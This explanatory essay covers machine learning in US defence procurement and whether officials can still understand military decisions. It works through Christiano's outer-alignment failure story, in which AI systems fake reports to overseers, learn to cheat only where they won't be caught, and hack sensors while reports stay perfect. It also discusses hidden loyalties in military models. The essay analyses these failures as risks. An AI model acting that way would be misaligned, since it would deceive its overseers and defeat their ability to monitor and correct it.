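# Machine learning in weapons design and defence procurement, and whether humans can still understand military decisions

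## How does a military decide what to buy, and who is meant to understand the decision?

Military acquisition is the process by which armed forces decide what they need, pay for it, have it designed, test it and put it into service. Procurement is the part of that process that covers buying, including the choice among bidders. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2014), a guide written for the US Congress, also counts a weapon's upkeep and disposal as part of acquisition. At many stages of this process, armed forces and their suppliers now use machine learning, which is software that engineers fit to data instead of writing rule by rule.

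In a 2021 story, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the worry that machines might one day both design weapons and choose which to buy, while the people formally in charge no longer know what they have or why. Judging that worry requires knowing who decides what at present, which is complicated even without AI.

### Buying 2,000 drones

Suppose the US Army wants 2,000 small reconnaissance drones, light enough for a backpack, so that a platoon can look over the next hill.

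The purchase starts with a requirement, a document that states what the drone must do, such as stay up for forty minutes and keep its video link under jamming. Until 2025 the Pentagon's Joint Staff checked these documents through a procedure called JCIDS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy then ended it, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). Under their memo, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), each service settles its own requirements. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) A joint board can still single out a service's requirement for change or cancellation, but only by exception. One service official welcomed the extra speed but asked whether it was "in the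 right direction."

Drones have since become a special case. In June 2026 Hegseth created a single office for unmanned systems, whose director answers to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's founding memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), makes the office responsible for refining drone requirements and gives it a large say in every later step. The change takes authority from the military services, according to Scanlon's press account, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

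The Army then writes a line for the drones into the president's annual budget request, and the new drone office can direct changes to it. Congress authorises the programme and separately appropriates the funds, and the Congressional Research Service tracks the differences between what the administration requested and what Congress granted. Members of Congress can question the department about any line, but the drone office leads the department's conversations with Congress about drones, and other parts of the department must coordinate with it before taking part.

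Most design happens outside government. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, calls for "solutions-based acquisition", in which officials describe an operational problem and companies respond with something they have modelled or built. The drawings, simulation results and source code largely stay with the maker, so an Army engineer can examine them only as far as the contract allows. The government keeps the Blue List of commercial drones and parts that have passed security and performance assessments. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which works with commercial technology firms, created the list, and DIU (2025) announced its transfer to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) that December. According to the Air Force Test Center's *DCMA champions 'Drone Dominance' objectives*, a military unit sponsors a new drone for the list and delivers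 it for inspection, and inspectors log every component. An official can use the log to find out where the camera came from, but not why the airframe has its particular shape.

A contracting officer, one of the few people who can legally commit the government to a contract, then issues a request for proposals. The request lists the factors the Army will use to judge bids and their order of importance. A company that thinks the terms are unfair can challenge them before bids are due. *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* (Winkler, 2026) describes the real counterpart to this imaginary purchase, for which the Army used a looser process. It put out a "call for solutions" in spring 2026. Over a dozen drones passed a screening on paper, and their makers flew them at a range in Alabama in June.

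The reasoning behind a purchase should be recorded during source selection, the formal comparison of bids. An evaluation board reads the proposals and records their strengths and weaknesses. A selection authority, normally a more senior official, uses the board's report to make the choice and signs a document explaining it. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or go to the Court of Federal Claims. Such protests bring the documents into the open. For example, GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out how an Army selection authority justified paying about $29 million more for the proposal with more recorded strengths.

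Protests work more often than the rulings alone suggest. Across the federal government, bidders filed 1,688 cases at GAO in fiscal 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). GAO upheld 14 percent of those it decided on the merits, but the "effectiveness rate" was 52 percent. That rate also counts cases in which the agency takes corrective action itself, as SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* explains. Congress has nonetheless made protesting riskier by penalising some unsuccessful protesters in the 2026 defence authorisation act. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), an article by lawyers in Washington Technology, found no wave of frivolous cases in the data.

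The faster routes leave less to protest about, and sometimes no one will hear a protest. The drone office can steer purchases into "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, and GAO generally declines to review who won them. Defaiya's *Skydio Wins U.S. Army Contract for 2,500 Reconnaissance Drones* (2026) reports that the Army went from bid to award in under 72 hours, which leaves little time to write or read a long comparison. However, the Army had already picked Skydio in two earlier rounds of the same programme, so it had done some of the comparison beforehand.

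Testers fly the drones and write reports. In Alabama, the Army picked five makers after flight demonstrations, then assessed whether they could manufacture at scale. Testers have always been valuable partly because they are independent of the office that wants the weapon. The Department of War's strategy returns most oversight of testing from the Pentagon's central test office to the individual services. For small drones, the unmanned-systems office oversees operational testing, decides when a model is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding.

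The drones then go to the troops. The Army had equipped more than 16 brigades with its first batch of platoon drones by the time it announced production of the second (U.S. Army, *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS*). There are fewer records from this point on. Hegseth's July 2025 drone memo (Department of Defense, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, 2025) tells the services to account for small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and no longer as durable property. It also calls for software updates within hours and "nightly model retraining" on each day's data, so the drone a platoon flies in March may behave differently from the one described in a January test report.

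GAO's auditors usually become involved even later, and they review whole programmes. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that the most expensive weapons programmes had wasted billions since 1990 and had often failed to deliver anything usable.

The July 2025 memo also lets officers bypass much of this process for some drones. A colonel may buy, test and train with drones of up to about 55 pounds, within statutory limits. After testing, the first general or admiral up the chain may approve large purchases of American models. Under the same memo, the department rates contracting officers on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, but not on whether they understood what they bought.

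Other countries divide these roles differently. France concentrates much of the work in one state agency, the Direction générale de l'armement. In Germany, the parliament's budget committee votes on individual large contracts.

### Machine learning, language models and agents

A machine-learning model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on examples, such as past contracts and whether the supplier delivered on time. A training program compares the formula's output with the known answer, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained model can then estimate how likely a new drone maker is to deliver late. Novak, Bouffard and Miles (2025), in *Accelerating the Future*, list this kind of prediction among the uses of AI in choosing suppliers and rate the human oversight it needs as "low", though they call their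 ratings initial estimates. That rating seems optimistic, since the forecast could cause a supplier's bid to fail.

A language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can draft a requirement, summarise a 300-page proposal or list its weaknesses. Novak and colleagues rate automated drafting of requirements as needing "high" oversight, which is sensible because the rest of the procurement depends on the requirement. When an official asks a language model for its reasons, it generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may match what led to the first answer or may just be the kind of reasons people usually give.

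An agent is an AI system, now usually a language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task over many steps without a person specifying each one. An Army buyer might ask an agent for a shortlist of drones. The agent could search the Blue List, pull delivery records, run a flight simulator, discard some candidates and write up the rest. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake, such as a misread battery figure, can remove a good drone before any person has seen its name. The agent's log may run to thousands of entries.

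In an ordinary computer program, an engineer can find the line that rejects any drone with less than forty minutes of flight time, but a large trained model has no such line. It has billions of unlabelled parameters, and training tends to spread each concept across many parameters and involve each parameter in many concepts. An engineer can inspect every parameter and repeat every multiplication without finding a reason that a selection authority could check. Machine learning models vary in how hard they are to understand, and a person can read a short decision tree in a minute. Researchers have tools that recover part of what happens inside large models, but a partial account is a weak basis for awarding a contract.

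### Traceable, explainable, contestable

People who want AI decisions to be "transparent" can mean at least three things, and a purchase can be transparent in one sense but not the others.

A decision is traceable when the record shows which person or system produced each finding behind it. Suppose a language model helps the evaluation board and marks one drone's radio as a weakness. The log lists the model's version, the time, the page of the proposal, and the name of the evaluator who accepted the finding. When the losing company asks why the radio counted against it, the model generates an explanation about jamming. Even with such a complete log, nobody can tell whether jamming affected the finding.

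So the finding fails the second test. A decision is explainable when an overseer can be given the reasons that in fact produced it, and the words "in fact" matter, because a plausible reason made up afterwards is easy to come by. (People do this as well. A board member who simply liked the demonstration pilot can write a very respectable paragraph about radios.)

A decision is contestable when an overseer or outsider could discover that it is wrong and get it changed. If the Army buys the cheapest drone on the Blue List that flies for forty minutes, anyone can follow the reasoning. But the decision is not contestable if the forty-minute figure came from the maker's own trials, rival firms never saw it, and the drones reached their units within a week under an agreement that GAO will not review. In that case, nobody outside would discover an error in the figure in time to do anything about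 it.

The Army can also correct a model's error without understanding the model. Suppose a model that nobody can interpret predicts that a drone will fail in the cold, and the Army drops the drone from a competition. The maker then flies it in a cold chamber for fifty minutes in front of Army witnesses. The Army puts the drone back in the competition, even though nobody ever learns what went wrong in the model.

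Of the three, contestability is probably the closest to what people want from human control, but it depends on the other two. The drone maker could go to the cold chamber only because somebody had told it which finding made its bid fail.

### Opaque models and opaque institutions

An organisation can be just as hard to understand as a machine, even when every tool inside it is simple. The discussion so far has considered only the difficulty of understanding the machine.

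The purchase of the 2,000 drones could also be hard to explain if no AI were involved. In this version, a staff officer copies the forty-minute flight time from an older requirement. Another office builds a scoring spreadsheet, which anyone can open, and gives flight time the most weight. The budget office lowers the price limit, which rules out lighter, more expensive batteries. The board applies the spreadsheet correctly, and the selection authority signs. The Army now owns 2,000 drones that fly for forty-five minutes but are so heavy that platoons leave them in the truck. Each official can explain their own part, but nobody can explain why the Army bought a reconnaissance drone that soldiers won't carry, because nobody made that decision.

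The Pentagon's purchasing system was hard to understand well before language models. The Federation of American Scientists' *The “Problematic” Defense Acquisition Structure* quotes an older Congressional Research Service report that attributed many of the defence acquisition structure's continuing problems to its "unparalleled complexity". Automated purchasing should not be judged as if a senior official had previously understood the whole system.

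Conversely, an institution can be transparent even when its model is opaque. For example, an Army lab might use a neural network that nobody can interpret to predict drones' battery life, but still test every drone in flight, publish the prediction errors, and name the person who can switch the model off.

The two problems need different fixes, because better tools for looking inside neural networks won't help with the staff officer's copied figure, and reorganising offices won't make a neural network readable. Each problem can also make the other worse if every office adds its own model and passes the output to the next office as plain fact. The unmanned-systems office created in June 2026 could help or make things worse. It puts requirements, budgets, contracting and testing under one director, so Congress now has one person to ask why the Army owns these particular drones, but that director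 also oversees the tests that might show the requirement was a bad idea.

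## How could an automated military become incomprehensible to the people in charge of it?

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Paul Christiano posted online in April 2021, follows machine learning as it spreads through the whole economy. Only part of the story is about the military. That part begins with a military that works quite well and shows, step by step, how officials could stop understanding the systems they own.

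In AI safety, a machine is "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want. The word "outer" in the title refers to one kind of failure, where the machines pursue the goal people trained them towards, but that goal was the wrong one.

### From judging designs to judging results

At the start of Christiano's story, defence contractors use machine learning to design new drones, and the Pentagon uses it to help decide which drones to buy and how to deploy them. Everyone expects automated systems to control the drones in battle, because people won't be able to follow a fast fight between machines. At this point, things still more or less make sense. Defence officials are scared because they don't know what the next war will look like, but they are more scared of falling a few years behind China, so they keep the boom going. This only requires machine learning to be useful enough to be worth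 paying for.

Then people can no longer tell why one robot is better than another, or whether the machine that designed it struck a sensible balance between cost and robustness. They also can't picture a war in which each side is shooting down billions of drones. An engineer looking at a conventional wing for the Army's 2,000 reconnaissance drones can argue about whether the weight saved is worth the lost stiffness. If a program proposes a wing that no human would have drawn, and the case for it is ten million simulated flights, the engineer can fly the wing but can't really judge whether its design tradeoffs are sensible.

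So people start to judge by results. They know that American cities survive the war games, and that seems good enough. Engineers also start to train the machines by results, as Christiano (2023) explained in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers. When people understand a field poorly, they let the machine act, measure what happens, and adjust it to make high-scoring actions more likely. He compared this to selecting an organism by how well it does, while ignoring how it makes decisions.

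Judging by results is reasonable. The Army did it in Alabama when it flew the competing drones, and a flight can expose a flaw that every engineer missed. A buyer who judges this way gives up explainable decisions, but the decisions can still be contestable if bad results come to light. This step requires both that people can't understand machine-made designs and that the designs perform well enough for armies to buy them anyway. If they performed no better than conventional designs, the Army could just buy a drone that people understand.

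One reader, commenting on the post, objected that modern technology is already enormously complex, yet somebody knows how each layer works. Even if a machine-designed mining robot looked like fractal art, the reader argued, its owners would have reports on its performance per dollar. Christiano replied that this seemed like the key question. He wrote that reports about outcomes are a kind of understanding, but the kind he is scared of, because they are a poor way to learn about a systemic danger that hasn't yet produced a bad outcome.

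Another comment described a more ordinary failure, in which a design program removes some structure from a car because no crash test requires it, and people then die in crashes they would have survived in a more conservatively designed car. This kind of failure seems much more likely in weapons over the next few years than anything in Christiano's ending. The commenter pointed out that human designers make the same mistake, and that engineers could add the missing test within a week. But they can do that only after somebody notices the crashes, and a flaw that makes a drone break only in a kind of battle nobody has fought yet could go unnoticed for years.

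### The city that fell in a war game

Christiano's main military example is a single sentence about a war game in which the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, as long as corrupted communications made everything inside look fine. In a later comment, he described the invaders as taking part in the illusion, so the defending system still got a good report after they took the city.

He doesn't spell out the training that would lead to this, but in a simple version, engineers might run the drones' control program through thousands of simulated battles. After each battle, a scoring program reads the messages coming out of the city and gives a high score if they report calm. The training process then adjusts the control program towards whatever scored well. Letting a strong attacker in while keeping the messages cheerful may be easier than holding the city, and it earns the same score.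 The messages are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the safety that people want.

This can happen even if nobody builds in hostility and the program can tell the messages from the city. When a reader complained that these stories always feature an AI too dumb to tell a measurement from the thing measured, Christiano answered that the systems in his story understand the difference clearly, but their training rewarded the measurement.

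The people in the story fix the problem without much trouble. They check satellites and other indicators as well as communications. They also let later discoveries change the score, so that a fraud exposed next year brings a large penalty. The machines learn to treat an early good report as only a clue to how things will look once people have had time to investigate.

This patch stops the original trick from working, because a satellite would show enemy vehicles in the streets. Each independent sensor makes deception harder, and at some point actually defending the cities becomes the easiest way to get a good score, so for a long stretch of the story the cities really are safe.

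However, the machines are still optimised to produce a set of readings. If a city has fallen but somebody has faked the messages, the satellite pictures and next year's investigation, that city gets the same score as a safe one. The patch makes the fake harder to produce, but it doesn't lower the score for a successful one.

The patch also came after somebody noticed the problem. Noticing it is easy in a war game because the computer running the game keeps its own record of who holds the city, which the umpires can look up, but a real war has no such record.

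It is also unclear what a machine learns from a correction. In his talk, Christiano said that a system caught cheating and penalised could learn not to cheat, or it could learn not to cheat in ways that people will catch. Either lesson would avoid the penalty, and he didn't know which one training would produce. He was particularly worried about training on every small failure that people manage to correct, since the machines might learn that only very large misbehaviour can succeed. A military that patched its systems after every war game would be training them this way. But Christiano thought that if the problem was real, there was a good chance of seeing fairly convincing demonstrations in a laboratory first.

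### When machines build the sensors

People in the story keep adding measurements and audit the auditors. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others are still recording. Machine-learning systems predict what huge numbers of sensors should show, so that anything odd stands out. When people first build these systems, they still understand the world well enough to be fairly sure that a disaster would trigger a report.

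Meanwhile, the army becomes too complicated for the officers in charge to understand, as automated systems take over the purchasing and fully automated contractors take over the building. Machines then begin to build and install the sensors too, along with the networks that carry the readings. Inspectors who want to know whether a factory makes household goods or weapons have to ask another machine-learning system. If they take the factory apart, they find only components whose purpose they can't work out.

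People can no longer contest a decision effectively when they can't understand how the evidence for it was produced. The drone maker's cold-chamber flight changed the Army's mind because the witnesses trusted the thermometer and the stopwatch. They would have learned much less if uninterpretable models had designed the chamber, recorded the temperature and written up the flight.

People in the story try to get around this by training watchdog systems to warn them of danger. At first the warnings lead to real fixes. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. The ordinary auditing systems report no problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report one they can't demonstrate in terms a person could follow, so consulting both doesn't help an official.

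A reader asked why some inspection system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano agreed that one would, if it could show people something they understood. His ending only works if the dangerous plans look acceptable even after somebody has pointed out every catch, perhaps because checking them would take an impossibly expensive experiment. He called this assumption one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

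This does look like the weakest step. An inspector might be able to discredit a whole network of sensors just by comparing one faked satellite image with a soldier's photograph of the same street. So the step requires people to keep almost no instruments of their own, and a defence ministry could choose to keep some. It also requires many systems to fail in the same way at the same time. Christiano acknowledged in his talk that one misbehaving AI wouldn't generally be a problem in such a world, because the others would oppose it or alert people. He suggested that a shock such as a war could remove that protection by making problems harder to detect and giving cover for strange behaviour, which is a particular concern for militaries because they have to plan for war.

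At the end of the story, machines hack and destroy the sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, yet the final reports are perfect. This ending requires far stronger assumptions than the earlier steps, and a reader can reject it and still believe that officials might end up with an army they don't understand.

Military systems that no person understands could be a problem even if they never turned on anyone, because an army might wait thirty years to find out whether its drones can win a war. Christiano said that it isn't inherently bad for only AI systems to understand something. Most people already rely on things they don't understand, and he gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, which would baffle him even though it delivers things. But the warehouse's customers find out within days whether their parcels have arrived.

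### Why nobody switches it off

For much of the story, people still understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would be accepting "military irrelevance", and its own machine-learning systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. People keep adding safeguards, but they strongly prefer ones that don't make their country less competitive. A rule that gave human engineers six months to study each new drone would probably be dropped.

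This argument holds only if the automated force is much stronger than a slower one that people understand, and if rivals won't agree to stop together. Armies have often been slow to adopt new technology, so neither is certain. One reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt until people understood the technology better. Christiano replied that this wasn't infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

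The countries in the story sign treaties, but people judge those by their results too. They know the treaties work, at least roughly, because nobody is dying. Another reader asked how they would know that nobody is dying, given how heavily people already depend on their news sources.

### How seriously Christiano took it

Christiano wrote that he had made alignment in the story somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent, and the outcome worse. He guessed that the story sat at the 10th to 20th percentile on each, meaning there was perhaps an 80 to 90 percent chance that alignment would turn out easier than in the story, and similar odds that society would cope less well. These figures don't give a probability for the story as a whole.

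In Christiano's story, people spot frauds, correct their mistakes and pay for more sensors. He doubted that real societies would be so capable or so united. He thought messier stories were likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft much earlier, people yell at each other, and the processes for correcting errors break down. In defence purchasing, that might mean years of ordinary-looking contract scandals, which would do a lot of damage but would at least leave evidence for auditors to find.

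The speed of progress matters a great deal. Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind of weird" world to one in which machines drive almost all progress would take 3 to 30 years. He centred his story on three years, which felt a bit fast to him, and thought much slower progress would make it significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He gave the same reason when a reader asked why he considered the outcome worse than he expected. The contracting process may therefore matter less than whether engineers and testers get years or weeks to study each generation of weapons before the next one replaces it.

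He also thought it unlikely that the machines would keep pursuing good-looking results exactly as their trainers had defined them. If they learned some other goal, he expected things to fail sooner and extra sensors to help less. In the 2023 talk, he gave his conclusions a probability of "tens of percent" rather than calling them "very likely". That is high for a catastrophe, but it is a judgement he did not support with a calculation.

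The earlier steps may have a precedent in finance. One commenter noticed that if you replace "AI" with "complex financial product", much of the story reads like the run-up to the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Bankers held products built out of other products, even the specialists admitted that they didn't fully understand them, and few people minded while the money was coming in. If the comparison is fair, good results can be enough to stop people asking how something works, even when no advanced AI is involved.

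### Competition between automated organisations

A post by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had prompted Christiano to publish. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes companies that automate their management, trade mostly with one another and stop using human banks, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them, and goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm.

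Critch mainly wants to explain why fixing one company or one AI system might not change the outcome. His "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to reach the same end regardless of who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler usually catches up. Critch tells several versions of his story. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. The banks fall behind in some versions and automate in others. The ending barely changes, because the slower organisations always lose out.

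At the Pentagon, this would mean that it hardly matters whether the Army first automates the writing of requirements or the evaluation of bids. Once one office is automated, any office where people still read everything would slow the process down, and everybody would complain about the delay.

In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's arsenals. In one version, the system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, people monitor its output, under public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions in both versions, and the same catastrophic war follows. The people in the second version are fully "in the loop", but they know only what the system reports, and their orders leave them little to decide. A selection authority who signs a contract award based on a machine-written evaluation could be in a similar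 position, with much lower stakes.

Christiano and Critch disagree about the cause of the problem. In the comments on his own post, Christiano insisted that every machine in his story is misaligned, and that the story is not about helpful machines whose interactions go wrong. If people could build aligned watchdogs, he wrote, the watchdogs would explain the risks to them as best they could. He thought aligned machines would be enough to prevent the outcome Critch describes. Critch thinks people should work on both the machines' goals and the competitive pressure, and that both are arguably necessary.

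Christiano seems right that honest machines would make an enormous difference. An official could ask why the Army should buy a particular drone and get a true answer in plain English. But the official would still need time to hear the answer and the authority to act on it, and an award made within 72 hours of the bid leaves little of either. Critch's argument applies to this lack of time and authority even if engineers make the machines completely honest.

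### Soldiers, citizens and the few people in control

Even if a military AI system is honest, it matters whom it reports to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from risks the army overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse orders. Automating the force weakens both checks.

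Governments would still have many reasons to automate their militaries. Kulveit and colleagues point to rivalry between states and the appeal of AI officials that never take bribes, build a personal following or object on grounds of conscience. Oversight boards might still exist formally, but the decisions could be too complex for people to review, and any review might depend on more AI.

In this account, the drift can happen even if every AI system follows its own specification, which is a large difference from Christiano's story. That makes the worry harder to dismiss by pointing to progress in alignment. But the account also requires AI to replace people in most of what a state does, not just in a few procurement offices.

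The argument about soldiers also applies to much smaller things than coups. If a drone is too heavy, a platoon can leave it in the truck. This is a crude check on procurement, but it works, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the scoring spreadsheet. An automated unit would remove that check because it would carry whatever the Army issued to it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual accounts, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is one of its two main targets. At least their treatment of the military is open to criticism, because they list the pressures on a government convincingly enough but don't follow any one army through the decisions that would end its dependence on soldiers. Christiano's story is less realistic in many ways, but readers can point to the step where they think it goes wrong.

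Researchers who study AI-enabled coups also worry about losing soldiers who can refuse orders, but they expect particular people to benefit. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. A head of state, or an executive at the company that trains the military's models, might need far fewer if the drones obeyed a small group. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a control model, and an inspector might not find it among billions of unlabelled parameters. The few people who knew about the loyalty would understand what the force was for, but Congress, the testers and most officers would not.

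Those people might be wrong. They would also be trusting machines they couldn't fully inspect, and they would have removed many of the people who could have stopped the machines from doing something else.

The two dangers call for different precautions. If the main danger is a misaligned machine, it might be sensible to give one small, expert team complete access to the military's AI systems and the power to shut them down. But a small group that wanted control of the army would probably try to control that team first.

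## What does machine learning already do in defence purchasing?

Christiano's story starts with the Pentagon using machine learning to help decide which drones to buy. American officials now do something close to that, at least when buying equipment that stops drones. But most of the AI in US defence purchasing does more routine work, such as drafting documents and forecasting demand for spare parts. The software that places orders without a person reviewing each one is much older than today's language models, and it seems mostly to follow rules written by people.

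### Finding out what is for sale

Buyers do market research before they settle a requirement, so that they don't ask for something nobody makes. In 2026 the US military spent a month testing commercial counter-drone products at an exercise called Falcon Peak. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American drone defence, puts the test data into a central store called the "tech arsenal" and uses AI agents to compare the products (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*).

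The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said he can, for example, ask in plain English for a radar that detects small drones at one to four kilometres, costs no more than $15,000, and has been tested in the last ten years. The software returns a table ranking the radars by performance. Ross expected the task force to take "days, not weeks" after the exercise to decide what to buy.

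People still make the purchase, and they can look up the test results of the top-ranked radar. They are less likely to notice a good radar that the agents left out by mistake. Ross himself said that the tool is only as good as the data that goes into it, and the ten-year window includes tests from before 2026, when the department published common standards for all its testing. Those older tests may have measured something slightly different, which a ranked table can hide.

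An Air Force contracting squadron at Incirlik, in Türkiye, is trying software from the company Eudia that lets staff ask questions about past contracts and market research and shows the answers in a table (Haroun, 2026, *Augmented Acquisition*). The staff then decide what to do with the answers.

Since December 2025 the Department of War has also given its workforce commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini, through a general-purpose platform called GenAI.mil. A buyer could use a chatbot to look for suppliers, compare prices or summarise a budget document. The chatbot produces text from whatever the buyer types or uploads, and the buyer decides whether to use it. This is probably the hardest kind of AI help to trace, because the contract file may contain only the finished memo, with no sign that a chatbot supplied some of the figures.

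### Writing the solicitation

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys fuel, food, medical supplies and spare parts for the US armed forces. Its energy branch has a tool called the Request for Proposal Generator. Harrington (2026), in *In case you missed it*, reported that the tool can draft a 200-page solicitation in under ten minutes, a job that used to take one to three weeks.

Much of that job is choosing clauses, the standard terms that regulations require for each kind of purchase. Deciding which clauses apply could take a specialist more than 48 hours, and the generator saves about 70 percent of that time, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國國防後勤局能源部導入 AI 採購 加速流程強化戰備*. The generator also assembles and formats the text. In September 2026 the energy branch was trying it on bulk petroleum and planned to extend it to all its purchasing divisions by the end of the year.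 A second tool answers staff questions and finds templates, which saves specialists hours of searching shared drives.

The generator produces only a first draft, which a contract specialist is supposed to check. Reading a 200-page draft at two minutes a page takes nearly seven hours, which offsets some of the time the software saves. The specialist can spot a wrong clause by comparing it with the regulation, without knowing how the software chose it. A missing clause is easier to overlook. In the old process, the specialist at least had to think about each clause before pasting it in.

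Eudia's review tool at Incirlik checks documents that officials have written, such as a justification for buying from a single company without competition. It flags missing citations or thin market research and cites the regulation behind each warning. The official can accept or reject each warning.

Haroun questions whether anyone can explain or audit whole documents generated by AI. Haroun runs the company that sells the alternative, and the 31 percent cut in purchasing time is the company's own early estimate. But the concern seems justified, because people who approve a machine's draft of a justification may not know why each sentence is there, as they usually would if they had written it themselves.

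The Army is testing a broader system for buying services, called Army MAX (Marketplace, Automation and eXecution) (Jamison, *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions*, August 2026). The office that needs a service enters its requirement through a guided form. The platform uses AI to check the requirement, find missing documents and help build the solicitation, and it can post notices to SAM.gov, the government's public contracting site. This replaces several rounds of messages between that office and the one that does the buying.

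Those messages are slow, but a contracting officer might use them to ask why a drone-repair contract needs a four-hour response time. A form that checks whether a requirement is complete won't necessarily catch one that is complete but unreasonable. Jamison doesn't say how many purchases have gone through the pilot, or whether an official approves each notice before it goes out.

### Reading the bids

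Before awarding a government contract, a contracting officer has to decide whether the company is fit to hold it. Army contracting officers use a bot called DORA, the Determination of Responsibility Assistant, to help with this, but they still make each decision themselves. *AI in Contracting* (Jewell, 2026), an essay by an Army contracting official, classes DORA as robotic process automation, meaning software that repeats an existing office procedure.

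The law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a solicitation in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI on their proposals. The AI could summarise a proposal, check whether it met the solicitation's terms, and point out possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make every final judgement and choose the winner. The notice allowed the command to use AI, but the command may not have used it on every bid.

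Recording strengths and weaknesses is most of what an evaluation board does. If an evaluator reads the whole proposal first, then runs the tool as a check, the tool can only help. If they start from the tool's list, they will probably catch a false weakness when they look up the page, but they may never find a strength the tool left out. The command would be keeping its promise that humans will decide in either case.

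The solicitation also described the tool as "an output-only system" and said that "any generated report data is not saved." So unless evaluators keep their own notes, nobody could later trace a finding back to the tool. The command may sensibly have wanted to keep bidders' confidential material out of the software, but evaluators could still put a copy of each report in the contract file. Burr & Forman advises losing bidders to ask about AI at their debriefings. The firm represents contractors, so it has an interest in disputes, but it is hard to see how else a bidder would find out. Some bidders have already gone to court, including one that blames AI for the outcome of a $450 million Army contract (Robles, 2026, *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*).

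Jewell proposes a pricing tool that would read a bill of materials with thousands of lines and give an "ideal" price for each, so that an analyst could look only at the lines where the bid differs. This would save a lot of tedious work. But if the Army has overpaid for a battery for years, a model trained on past contracts might give the inflated price as the ideal one, and the analyst would skip that line. Most of the other uses in Jewell's essay, such as narrowing the field of bidders and drafting the text that explains a choice, are also proposals.

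### Buying without a buyer

DLA has let software called Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE) award small contracts since 2004. If a unit asked for forty medical headlamps, PACE could post the request online, collect quotes, compare them with earlier prices after adjusting for quantity and time, choose a supplier and issue the order. It could choose after three days for purchases up to $3,000, and generally waited fourteen days for those up to $100,000. A human buyer saw the case only if a quote failed one of the programmed checks.

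The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) counted 333,304 fully automated awards made by the system (PACE) in fiscal years 2008 to 2010, worth more than $1.5 billion in total. PACE put a contracting officer's electronic signature on each award without notifying the officer.

The inspector general called this unlawful, because people can't approve a contract they have never seen. DLA disagreed, arguing that PACE was the officer's "electronic agent", which the law allows, and that officers only needed to know its rules for handling orders. This is fairly reasonable for a system like PACE, whose rules an officer can learn in a training course. The argument would be much weaker for a large trained model, since nobody could teach the officer what rules it follows.

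The auditors also found a flaw in PACE's pricing rule, which used one fixed percentage to decide whether a price was acceptable, whatever the size of the order. A 25 percent allowance comes to $750 on a $3,000 order but $22,500 on a $90,000 one. Because the rule was written down, the auditors could criticise it and DLA could change it. In December 2011, during the audit, DLA upgraded PACE so that each supply chain could adjust the percentage. It also planned to allow different limits for different order sizes.

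But by then PACE had been running for seven years. One DLA supply centre drew its price-review sample for September 2010 from the most expensive small purchases, and the sample contained no PACE awards. At another centre, auditors examined reviews covering 671 awards, 27 of which came from PACE. Anyone with access could have understood the pricing rule, but the people responsible for checking prices mostly reviewed other contracts.

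DLA still buys this way. Perry (2025), in *DLA’s Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades*, reported that a later programme made about 151,311 awards between June 2023 and May 2024, worth $1.086 billion in total and about $7,200 each on average. A team of 30 ran the programme, handling roughly 5,000 awards per person, and DLA would have needed more than 400 extra specialists to do the work by hand. Perry describes automated solicitation, evaluation and award but does not mention machine learning or give the share of awards that no human saw.

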